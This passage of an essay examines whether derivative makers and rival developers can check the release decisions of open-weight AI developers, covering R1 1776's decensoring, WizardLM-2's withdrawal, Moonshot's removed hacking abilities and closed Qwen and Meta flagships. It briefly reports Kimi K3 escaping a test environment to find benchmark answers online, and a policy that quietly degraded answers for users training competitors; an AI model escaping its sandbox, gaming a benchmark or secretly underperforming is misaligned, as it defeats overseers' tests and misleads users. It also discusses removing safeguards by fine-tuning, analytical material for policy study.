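Removing the censorship did not make the answers reliable. The original R1 can also be made to answer most of these questions, so its weights already contained the knowledge. The researchers compared its answers with those of R1 1776, using two OpenAI models as judges. GPT-4.1 judged R1's answer more accurate in 58% of cases and R1 1776's in 42%, while o3 preferred R1's in 62.5%. In one example, GPT-4.1 marked down R1 1776 for wrongly describing the activist Qin Yongmin as a student leader in the Tiananmen protests. These percentages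 show only which answer the judge preferred, so both answers to a question could be wrong, or both right.

Perplexity also made a smaller version with 70 billion weights. In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) examined it with a program that searches for topics a model refuses to discuss. The full-precision model answered questions about the Chinese Communist Party, but a quantized copy went back to refusing some of them. Fine-tuning often changes each weight only slightly, so rounding the weights may undo part of it. Someone who downloads a quantized copy could therefore get some of the censorship that Perplexity had removed.

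The two studies disagree about how much censorship there was to remove at this size. DeepSeek's own 70-billion-weight version censored only 0.15% of the prompts in *R1dacted*, but Rager and colleagues found that it censored criticism of the party. The reason for the disagreement is unclear, but it is clear that the full-size R1 did censor and that Perplexity changed that.

R1 1776 undid DeepSeek's decision only for people who switched to it. DeepSeek had little reason to respond, because its app still gave users censored answers and the state's constraints applied to the company whatever Perplexity did.

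### The version of gpt-oss that OpenAI kept back

Developers usually build a chat model in two steps. Pretraining produces a model that continues any text, and further training turns it into an assistant that answers questions and refuses some of them. Some developers also publish the pretrained version, as Meta did with Llama 3, and many researchers and fine-tuners prefer to start from it. When OpenAI published gpt-oss in August 2025, it released only the finished assistant. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), both sizes are reasoning models.

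Less than two weeks after OpenAI released gpt-oss-20b, Jack Morris, a doctoral student at Cornell Tech and a researcher at Meta, released a derivative called gpt-oss-20b-base. VentureBeat's *This researcher turned OpenAI's open weights model gpt-oss-20b into a non-reasoning base* describes the derivative as faster, less constrained and no longer reasoning before it writes. Morris did not need permission because OpenAI had chosen the Apache licence.

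Morris's *gpt-oss-20b-base* is a LoRA fine-tune of the assistant OpenAI published, according to its model card, so Morris did not recover OpenAI's pretrained weights. The fine-tune adds about 60 million parameters, 0.3% of the model's 21 billion, and applies to only a few layers. The other layers are exactly as OpenAI released them and keep the effects of the training Morris wanted to undo. The result behaves like a pretrained model, but nobody outside OpenAI can measure how closely it resembles the original.

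An imitation of the pretrained model, made from the finished assistant, is good enough for some purposes. A writer who wants a model to continue a story in the same style may not care how it came to do so. But a researcher who wants to know what OpenAI's later training changed needs the real pretrained weights for comparison, and the imitation can't supply them.

The same limit applies to a model's size, since outsiders can compress a published model but cannot enlarge it without a new training run.

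### The licence of Stable Diffusion 3

Fine-tuners can change a model's weights but not its licence. That limit mattered in June 2024, when Stability AI released the medium-sized version of Stable Diffusion 3. Users complained that it drew human bodies badly. The chief executive of Civitai, a large site for sharing image models, was not very worried about this because, as 404 Media's *Stable Diffusion 3's Disastrous Launch Could Change the AI Landscape Forever* explains, Civitai's hobbyists were used to modifying and improving Stability AI's models.

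Civitai was more worried about the licence than about the model's problems with anatomy. It had relied on the permissive licences of earlier Stable Diffusion models and did not trust the wording of the new licence. Hobbyists could perhaps fix the anatomy themselves, but a company that built a service on the model could not change the licence terms.

Stability AI gave way within weeks, conceding in its *License Update* that the model had not met the community's expectations and that the commercial licence had caused "some confusion and concern" (Stability AI, 2024). The revised licence, dated 5 July, made commercial use free for anyone with annual revenue of up to $1 million and set no limit on the number of images people could create. The company also promised never to ask people who kept to the terms to delete their images or fine-tuned models, and said a much improved model would follow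 in the coming weeks.

This is the clearest case in which derivative makers reversed a model developer's decision. They did not need a derivative of the disputed model, because they could keep using earlier versions of Stable Diffusion and Stability AI wanted them back. The company's statement mentions hobbyists who "improve our models and distribute them" among the people who would still pay nothing. Like Redis, Stability AI restored only part of what it had taken away, because a licence with a revenue limit is not open source.

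A year later the company tightened its terms again. Its 2024 promises had covered only people who followed its acceptable use policy, and a new version of that policy, effective 31 July 2025, banned sexually explicit images. Civitai's *Update on Stability AI Acceptable Use Policy Change* (2025) announced that the site would remove Stability AI's core models from its image generator on 30 July to comply. A free software licence does not let the owner add restrictions in this way after release.

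Civitai also continued to depend on Stability AI after joining a plan to support capable new models under approved open source licences. Its partners included ComfyOrg, which develops a popular program for running image models. Civitai listed a governance framework and a survey of users among the group's initial activities. Whatever came of the plan, Civitai's generator still offered Stability AI's models when the policy changed in 2025.

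### The withdrawal of WizardLM-2

Outsiders can undo a developer's withdrawal of a model more easily than any other release decision, because they only have to keep their copies. In April 2024 researchers at Microsoft published WizardLM-2, whose largest version they had fine-tuned from Mistral's Mixtral 8x22B. Microsoft deleted it from GitHub and Hugging Face within hours. The team apologised in a post that Android Authority reproduces, saying that it had "accidentally missed" toxicity testing, which checks whether a model produces abusive or hateful text.

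Several people had downloaded the files of Microsoft's deleted language model and uploaded them elsewhere, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test*. Microsoft declined to comment. It would have had little basis to object on licensing grounds, since the WizardLM team's release post had put the largest version under the Apache licence.

OctoAI, a company that ran models for customers, offered WizardLM-2 under a different name. It also arranged for a testing firm, Vijil, to run the kind of toxicity test that Microsoft's researchers had missed. The table shows some of the pass rates from OctoAI's *Toxicity test results for WizardLM 2 8x22B*. The last row is the plain average of all nine categories.

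| Pass rate (%) | Mixtral 8x22B, the original | WizardLM-2 | Mixtral 8x7B Instruct, an older chat model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insults | 75.6 | 96.5 | 95.4 |
| Profanity | 79.6 | 96.4 | 96.4 |
| Attacks on people's identity | 86.8 | 100 | 99.0 |
| Hostile prompts (only 50) | 100 | 96.0 | 100 |
| Average of nine categories | 89.5 | 98.3 | 98.5 |

OctoAI's overall score for the older chat model, 92.93, is lower than the model's score in any single category, so at least one of the figures must be wrong. If the category scores are right, WizardLM-2 was about as safe as an ordinary chat model and considerably safer than the model it came from. Microsoft may have had other tests in mind, and OctoAI had a commercial interest in a good result. Still, on this evidence the missing test would probably not have uncovered much.

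The withdrawal of WizardLM-2 hardly reduced its availability. In 2026, a user-uploaded copy was still on Hugging Face, with 9,808 downloads in a month. OpenRouter was also still offering the model to paying customers that year, listed under Microsoft's name as *WizardLM-2 8x22B*.

### The abilities that Moonshot left out

Moonshot left some material out of the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, its October 2026 open-weight model, to make the model worse at hacking.

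According to Andreas Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), the model's ability to find and exploit software flaws rose steadily as Moonshot trained it further, although nobody had set out to teach it to hack. Moonshot traced the increase to security-related material in its general training data and to security tasks in the reinforcement learning. It removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) quotes a company statement that the aim was to avoid publishing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

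Moonshot also trained a version without these cuts, so their effect can be measured. Moonshot's test measures whether a model can turn recently disclosed flaws in real software into working attacks. Constantin (2026) reports the scores in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
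| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% |

Further training would have raised the score by 57.2 points, and the cuts reduced that gain by 9.5 points, about a sixth. Hacking evidently depends heavily on general programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to keep. Maier thinks the comparison is valuable and rare but points out that 81% is a high score for a model that anyone can download.

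The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the released model independently. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares it with a closed model that Anthropic released in June, using three new simulated networks with stronger defences than before. The two models performed about equally well, and neither completed the hardest network. No open-weight model had reached this level before, but closed models had done so months earlier, which is consistent with Moonshot's stated aim. AISI estimated in July that open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones in this field, and it thinks that gap has broadly held.

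Adding what Moonshot left out would be harder than what Perplexity did, because DeepSeek-R1 already contained the answers that Perplexity wanted. Somebody would have to teach the model an ability it never acquired. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) found that filtering a subject out of pretraining gives open-weight models safeguards that resist tampering.

Moonshot's cuts are probably less robust than that. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with much more training on top, and according to Maier, Moonshot made the cuts in the later stages of training. A company with enough data, engineers and chips could presumably repeat those stages without the cuts. The cost would be closer to that of Cursor's work on Kimi K2.5 than to that of a hobbyist's fine-tuning run. The weights came out only on 4 November, so there has been little time for anyone to try.

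There may also be little reason to try, since the gap to the uncut version is less than ten points and DeepSeek's model already scored higher than K3.1 Pro on Moonshot's own test. One developer's restraint has limited effect if a rival publishes a similar model without the same restraint.

The prospect of derivatives may have influenced Moonshot's choice of method. People who hold a model's weights can train its safeguards away, so a developer who wants a lasting limit has to leave something out of the model. If that is why Moonshot made the cuts, derivative makers affected its decision before any of them had worked on the model, but they did not get a less restricted model as a result. Moonshot argues that open-weight models help organisations inspect and secure their own software, and the cuts also leave these legitimate users with a slightly weaker tool.

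### Undoing a release

In all the cases with a derivative or a copy, outsiders wanted more from a model than its developer allowed. They can loosen a developer's restrictions, but they cannot undo a release they consider reckless, because no derivative can recall weights that others have already copied.

Adding restrictions to a released model is not hard. In one experiment, *R1dacted* fine-tuned a small Qwen model on 1,000 examples of reasoning, then repeated the training with 30 censored answers about Taiwan mixed in. The second model censored its answers to 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan, and its scores in mathematics and science hardly changed. The censorship also spread to other political subjects. A group that wanted a more cautious version of a published model could use similar methods, and WizardLM-2 shows that a derivative can be much less toxic than its original.

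Such a derivative protects the people who choose it. A company that runs a chatbot for schoolchildren has good reason to prefer one. But the derivative does not stop someone who wants the model for a harmful purpose, because that person can still download the original. Mixtral 8x22B remained available after Microsoft's researchers made a less toxic version of it.

Numbers make the difference clearer. A restriction stays effective only if nobody who has the weights removes it and shares the result. Hugging Face lists 285 fine-tuned versions of DeepSeek-R1. Suppose that each came from a separate team, and that each team independently had a 1% chance of removing a particular restriction. The chance that none of them did so would be

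0.99²⁸⁵ ≈ 0.06

so the restriction would fail with a probability of about 94%, even though 99% of teams left it alone. For a safeguard that outsiders want to add, the odds run the other way. If 284 teams added it and one did not, people could still use the one model without it, as well as the original.

A developer who regrets releasing a model's weights cannot take back the copies other people have downloaded. Microsoft could not retrieve WizardLM-2 a few hours after releasing it. Constantin reports that Kimi K3 attracted scrutiny in August 2026 because it had escaped from a test environment to look for a benchmark's answers online. Moonshot could train K3.1 Pro differently, but it could not change the copies of K3 that other people already had. By contrast, the developer of a closed model can update its safeguards for every user at once because the model runs on the company's own servers.

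Software forks can't withdraw a release either. OpenOffice stayed available after its developers left, and no fork could have changed that. This seldom mattered, because none of the people who forked OpenOffice, Redis and Terraform thought the software was too dangerous to publish. They were protesting against neglect or tighter terms, and a copy of the code gave them what they wanted.

Outsiders who object to a release have to act before the weights come out. Moonshot has left them little time. It launched K3 on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July, and it launched K3.1 Pro twelve days before publishing that model's weights. The British and American government institutes that test AI models published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) during the first interval, when Moonshot could still have decided to withhold K3's weights.

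## Decisions to withhold a model or stop releasing

A developer cannot recall weights it has published, but if it keeps a model's weights private, outsiders have nothing to download. Software owners also restrict later versions, as HashiCorp did with Terraform. Software forks have survived because their programmers can write the next version from the last public one, which is how LibreOffice overtook OpenOffice. The next version of a model usually comes from a new training run, which few makers of derivatives can afford. Meta and Alibaba, two of the largest publishers of open weights, both withheld flagship models in 2026. Most people who had built on their earlier releases used another developer's model or trained their own.

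### Alibaba keeps Qwen4-Max private

By January 2026 Alibaba's Qwen models were the most widely adopted open family, with more than 700 million downloads on Hugging Face, according to the venture capital firm a16z. On 16 November Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max, which customers can use only through the company's own services. Only one earlier model in the Max series, Qwen3.8-Max from August, had public weights, according to a summary on the Korean forum PyTorchKR, *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델* (2026). The launch was therefore a smaller break with past practice than Stan (2026) suggests in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*, which contrasts it with earlier Qwen flagships. Alibaba promised to publish smaller Qwen4 models, but its announcement did not mention weights for Qwen4-Max or give a reason for withholding them.

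People who hold the Qwen3.8-Max weights are missing a good deal. Both models have 2.4 trillion weights, but Qwen4-Max uses 71 billion of them for each token and Qwen3.8-Max uses 95 billion. On Alibaba's own test of office work, the new model also needs 24% to 35% fewer tokens per task. If the compute for a task is proportional to the tokens and to the weights in use, Qwen4-Max needs this fraction of the old model's compute:

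(71 / 95) × (0.65 to 0.76) ≈ 0.49 to 0.57

A company that runs Qwen3.8-Max on its own chips does about twice as much calculation for the same work. Fine-tuning can't close that gap, because much of the saving comes from a redesigned architecture.

Qwen4-Max came first on only 4 of the 16 tests that Alibaba reported. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a programming test, it scored 48.5, while Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 scored 67.2. Anyone can download Kimi K3.1 Pro, so outsiders who wanted Qwen4-Max for programming may have little reason to rebuild it.

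Qwen also lost its technical lead, Lin Junyang, who resigned in March 2026 with a one-line post that named no new project. In a software project, such a departure might begin a fork. Lin could download the published Qwen weights like anyone else, but Alibaba owned the training data, the training code and the chips. Open releases continued after Lin left, with Alibaba publishing Qwen3.8-Max five months later, and no public evidence connects the resignation to the decision about Qwen4-Max.

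### Meta closes its models and partly reopens them

Meta released the first Llama 4 models in April 2025 and announced a much larger one, Behemoth, which it then postponed. A year later it launched Muse Spark, the first model from its new Superintelligence Labs. People could use Muse Spark on Meta's website and in its app, but they could not download it. The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model* describes it as Meta's first AI model without open weights. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.3*, a page on the company's developer site, still lists Llama 4 as the newest Llama.

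Five days after launching Muse Spark 1.2 without its weights, Meta changed course again and promised to publish them, according to Patience (2026) in *Meta Reopens Its Models*. On the same day, 10 August, Meta released Muse Glimmer under the Apache licence. That model has 30 billion weights and runs on a personal computer.

Meta released the larger model on 15 October as Muse Spark Open. The same day, PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) announced tools for fine-tuning it. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) gives its size as 816 billion weights, with 42 billion used at a time. According to Chen's *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions* (2026), Meta gave the model extra safety training before releasing it.

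Outsiders waited 71 days for the Muse Spark Open weights. AiSeek's *Meta Releases Muse Spark Open* (2026) notes that the weights come with licence terms and that Meta ranks the model below Muse Wonder, which it had released three days earlier without weights. By the end of 2026, Meta's policy was to publish the weights of some models but not of its best one.

### Where derivative makers went

Nobody seems to have carried on the Llama line as LibreOffice carried on OpenOffice. NVIDIA came closest in 2025, when it cut the largest Llama 3.1 model from 405 billion weights to 253 billion and trained it further. It trained its next generation of models from scratch. Several other companies that had built on someone else's weights also stopped using them.

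| Company | Earlier starting point | What it used next |
|---|---|---|
| Nous Research | Llama 3.1, for Hermes 3 and the larger Hermes 4 models | A ByteDance model, for Hermes 4.3 (December 2025) |
| Prime Intellect | Alibaba's QwQ-32B, for INTELLECT-2 | A Z.AI model, for INTELLECT-3 (November 2025) |
| NVIDIA | Llama 3.1 and 3.3, for Llama Nemotron | Its own pretraining, for Nemotron 3 (December 2025) |
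| Arcee | Llama, Mistral and Qwen models | Its own pretraining, for Trinity (December 2025) |
| Cursor | Kimi K2.5, for both Composer 2 models | Pretraining with SpaceXAI (announced May 2026) |

Four of these five moves came before Meta closed its models in April 2026, so they cannot have been responses to that decision. Better base models had become available from other developers. Nous Research built its largest Hermes 4 model on Llama 3.1 in August 2025, although Llama 4 had been out for four months.

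Fine-tuners who have kept their data and training scripts can switch to another base model fairly easily, so they have little reason to spend millions training a successor to Llama. The programmers behind LibreOffice, by contrast, had put years of work into one body of code and would have lost that work by starting from another office suite.

It is too early to say the same about Qwen. Qwen4-Max launched less than three weeks ago, and derivative makers may be waiting for the smaller Qwen4 models.

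### Training a new model instead

People who cannot get a model's weights, or do not want to depend on them, can train a model of their own.

EleutherAI began this way in July 2020, when volunteers decided to reproduce GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights that OpenAI had just announced and offered only through its own service. They had no weights or code to start from, so they first assembled the Pile, a public training set of about 825 gigabytes of text. They then trained a series of models on chips that Google and the cloud company CoreWeave provided, ending in February 2022 with GPT-NeoX, which has 20 billion weights.

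After some 20 months of work, EleutherAI had a model about a ninth of GPT-3's size. Researchers could examine the inner workings of its models, and other groups used its dataset, the Pile, but OpenAI still did not publish GPT-3.

OpenLLaMA had an easier target, the first LLaMA, which Meta released in February 2023 only to researchers who applied for it, under a licence that banned commercial use. Two researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, Xinyang Geng and Hao Liu, trained new models with the same architecture on RedPajama, a public imitation of LLaMA's training data. They released the weights under the Apache licence, and users could load them into programs written for LLaMA because the architecture matched. The largest OpenLLaMA model had 13 billion weights, compared with 65 billion for Meta's largest. It trained on a trillion tokens, which would cost about $120,000 by the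 rule of thumb at October 2026 prices.

In July 2023 Meta released Llama 2 under a licence that allowed most commercial use. OpenLLaMA was one of several permissively licensed models released in the preceding months, so it may have influenced Meta slightly, but there is no evidence that it did. Once Llama 2 was available, most people no longer needed OpenLLaMA.

Black Forest Labs is most like a software fork in who founded it. Its founders include Robin Rombach, Andreas Blattmann and Patrick Esser, who helped create Stable Diffusion and then worked at Stability AI. They left in early 2024. On 1 August, seven weeks after Stability AI's unpopular release of Stable Diffusion 3, they released their own image generator, FLUX.1, and announced $31 million of investment led by Andreessen Horowitz. In the company's own comparisons, the two strongest versions of FLUX.1 outperformed Midjourney, OpenAI's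 DALL-E 3 and the best version of Stable Diffusion 3. Hobbyists soon made many adapters for FLUX.1. In December 2025 the company raised another $300 million at a valuation of $3.25 billion.

LibreOffice's founders reused OpenOffice's code, but the former Stability AI employees who made FLUX.1 built a new model with their own expertise and investors' money. Departing experts can evidently overtake their former employer, but hobbyists who disliked Stable Diffusion 3 could not have done so without similar expertise and funding.

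The new company also made release decisions much like the old one's. It published the fastest version of FLUX.1 under the Apache licence, released a better version for non-commercial use only, and kept the best version for paying customers. Users who switched to FLUX.1 got a stronger model but had no more say over its terms than they had over Stability AI's.

Arcee, an American company that maintains the popular model-merging program mergekit, used to fine-tune and merge other developers' models for business customers. Its chief executive, Mark McQuade, gave two main reasons for training its own models from scratch instead. He was uneasy about depending on other companies' releases, and many of the best open-weight models came from China, which some American customers distrusted or could not use. Arcee also wanted to know what data had gone into its models.

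In January 2026 Arcee released Trinity Large, which has 400 billion weights and uses 13 billion at a time. Arcee trained it on 17 trillion tokens with 2,048 chips in about a month. The Trinity series cost about $20 million, including salaries and data. Arcee also published a version from partway through pretraining, before any training as an assistant, which is the kind of version OpenAI withheld when it released gpt-oss. A firm with about 30 employees and $20 million can therefore train its own base model instead of relying on another developer's, though Trinity Large did not match the best closed models of the time.

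### Are open weights a restraint on developers?

The argument that people can leave a developer became a political dispute in July 2026. Moonshot had launched Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came close to the best American ones, and some officials in Washington were reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. On 24 July, 25 companies and groups published an open letter against restrictions, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), Kimi K3 prompted the letter.

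The signatories begin by crediting free software with giving the country a shared base of knowledge, then make three claims about open weights. First, startups and universities can build on an advanced model without training one. Second, when many companies can offer the same model, they compete harder and prices fall. Third, a customer with its own copy need not fear becoming "locked into a single provider".

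Only the third claim concerns a power that users have over a developer, and it is well founded for models already released. A company that has built its work on Qwen3.8-Max can keep running it whatever Alibaba does with Qwen4-Max. Alibaba cannot cut off the company's access or raise its price, but the company has no claim to Qwen4-Max.

In *Open weights are quietly closing up*, Alderson applies the economic theory of contestable markets to model prices. In such markets, a few dominant firms behave competitively because customers have a cheap alternative. Dozens of companies run open-weight models for customers, generally for less than a tenth of the leading closed models' price per token. Alderson expects that a huge number of customers would switch if the closed developers raised their prices fivefold, and this possibility restrains prices even if few customers ever switch.

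Alderson admits the theory assumes that newcomers can enter a market with almost no unrecoverable costs, which is plainly untrue of training a leading model. Existing weights hold down the price of whatever they can already do, because any hosting company can offer them, but they therefore put much less pressure on the price of abilities that only closed models have. Alderson makes a similar comparison with generic medicines, which push drug companies to cut prices and look for newer treatments.

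The signatories accept that a developer loses control of weights after release and that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse". But they argue that closed models can also fail or be broken into, and that defenders against cyberattacks need models as capable as the attackers'. They ask policymakers to avoid premature restrictions and to fund computing power for startups and researchers.

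Three of the largest closed-model developers had not signed the letter on the first day (Constantin, *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*, 2026). Google and OpenAI signed over the weekend, leaving Anthropic as the only leading American lab that declined, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). Microsoft's updated copy of the letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), lists more than 270 signatories by 3 August, including Black Forest Labs, Arcee and EleutherAI. None of the signatories promised to publish anything by signing, and Meta signed while its own Muse Spark was closed.

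Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on 27 July in *Our position on open-weights models*. He denied ever advocating a ban and called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good. His main worry is that authoritarian governments will build more powerful AI than the United States, and he thinks this danger does not depend on whether they publish the weights. His second worry is that people could use a powerful model for cyberattacks or biological attacks. He says open weights may carry a higher risk because safeguards and monitoring are hard to apply and "once weights are released they cannot be withdrawn".

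A ban on use by American companies would not help with misuse, Amodei argues, because the people who plan such attacks are unlikely to be legitimate businesses. He supports three other measures:

- keeping powerful chips and chipmaking equipment from China
- acting against industrial-scale distillation, which means training a model on large amounts of a stronger model's output
- mandatory safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed

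The two sides disagree less than the publicity suggested. Both accept that released weights cannot be recalled, that open weights increase competition in at least some uses, and that lawmakers should address illegitimate distillation with targeted rules. They disagree about whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers. The signatories think it does, at least in cybersecurity, and Amodei thinks the opposite is at least as likely.

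The evidence differs by field. BNN Bloomberg's *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026) reports that Hugging Face used a Chinese open-weight model to defend itself against an attack by OpenAI's agents, because closed models restricted that kind of security work. This supports the signatories. Amodei's example is biology, where he fears that a capable model could help somebody make a dangerous virus quickly, while a vaccine takes years to produce and distribute even in the best case. A security team can often repair its software within days, so both sides may be right about their own example.

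Nvidia and Anthropic also have money at stake, since Nvidia sells chips used to run open-weight models and Anthropic sells access to closed ones. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that critics, including Trump's adviser David Sacks, fear regulatory capture, meaning that large companies could use safety rules to keep out competitors. Amodei's proposal partly guards against this by applying the same tests to closed models and exempting less capable ones. The tests could also prevent some harmful releases.

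Developers cannot recall released weights, so users can keep using a model whatever the developer later decides. This permanence also worries Amodei, and it may lead a cautious developer to withhold its next model. In that case, it protects current users but leaves future ones somewhat worse off.

### Rival releases as a check

Thousands of Llama derivatives existed when Meta stopped publishing weights, and they evidently did not deter it. Derivative makers also did not get Meta to reopen its models. Open-weight releases by rival developers have a better record as a check on such decisions. In four cases since 2025, a developer published weights after a competitor's release attracted wide attention.

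| Developer | Rival's release | Weights the developer then published | Model it kept private |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu | DeepSeek R1, January 2025 | Ernie 4.5, June 2025 | Ernie 5.0, November 2025 |
| OpenAI | DeepSeek R1, January 2025 | gpt-oss, August 2025 | GPT-5, August 2025 |
| Alibaba | Kimi K3, July 2026 | Qwen3.8-Max, August 2026 | Qwen4-Max, November 2026 |
| Meta | DeepSeek's and Moonshot's models | Muse Glimmer and Muse Spark Open, August and October 2026 | Muse Wonder, October 2026 |

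Baidu, a Chinese search company, is the clearest example of a developer changing a release decision because of a rival's release. Its chief executive, Robin Li, had argued for years that closed models were superior. In February 2025 Baidu announced that it would open Ernie 4.5, and Li told investors that DeepSeek had taught the company how much publishing its best models could help adoption.

Less than two weeks after R1 came out, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in a public question session that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about open source. He added that not everyone at the company agreed and that changing the policy was not its highest priority. OpenAI published gpt-oss six months later.

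Meta's case involves several motives. Fortune (2026) reports that an essay by Mark Zuckerberg presented openness as critical to challenging DeepSeek and Moonshot, and urged Washington to support American efforts. Patience thinks Meta's open models are best understood as a way to get its AI onto computers it does not control. These explanations are compatible, since Chinese developers had been winning the users Meta wanted.

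There is less evidence about Alibaba. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* describes Alibaba's release as an answer to Kimi K3, but there is no known statement from the company about its motive. Alibaba unveiled the model 17 days after Moonshot launched K3, so it must have trained most of it beforehand. K3 could have affected the decision to publish the weights, but probably not the decision to build the model.

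Competition from free models can push a developer to cut its prices without publishing weights. Moonshot published the weights of K3.1 Pro on 4 November, and 12 days later Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max without weights. Alibaba competed on price instead, charging 25% less than before for input and 70% less for input that the system has already processed and stored. The lower prices may be due more to the new model's efficiency than to competition from Moonshot, but they are what Alderson's theory would predict.

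In every row of the table, the developer also had or soon built a model that it kept to itself. A company loses little by giving away a model if a rival already offers one of similar quality for free, and it may gain users, but it loses much more by giving away something nobody else has. Rival releases therefore seem to lead developers to publish better models, but not their best ones.

Derivative makers have some influence on this competition because developers want to attract them. Li spoke about adoption, and Meta made sure that tools for fine-tuning Muse Spark Open were ready on the day of release. A developer whose models nobody adapts has less to gain from publishing them. But derivative makers have this influence only while several developers are competing for them.

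Alderson feared that within a year most of the best open-weight developers might stop publishing, which would let a handful of companies raise prices. Since then, Meta has resumed publishing, at least in part, while Alibaba has withheld its newest flagship. Moonshot still publishes its best models, but its competitors' decisions suggest that it could stop at any time.

In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Databricks co-founder Konwinski wants a supply of open models that does not depend on developers' decisions to withhold models or stop releasing them. He objects that a few private companies now decide who may work on leading models. One example is an Anthropic policy that could quietly worsen its model's answers when a user seemed to be training a competing system. Anthropic dropped the policy after researchers complained, so protest reversed the decision without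 anyone outside the company having the model's weights.

Konwinski's remedy is a research commons in which universities, companies and governments would share chips, staff and access to the best models. Konwinski concedes that even a well-funded commons could not match the budgets of the largest private labs, and puts the full cost of a new leading model in the billions of dollars. The commons might therefore keep good open models available if companies stopped publishing theirs, but it would not replace the models they withheld.
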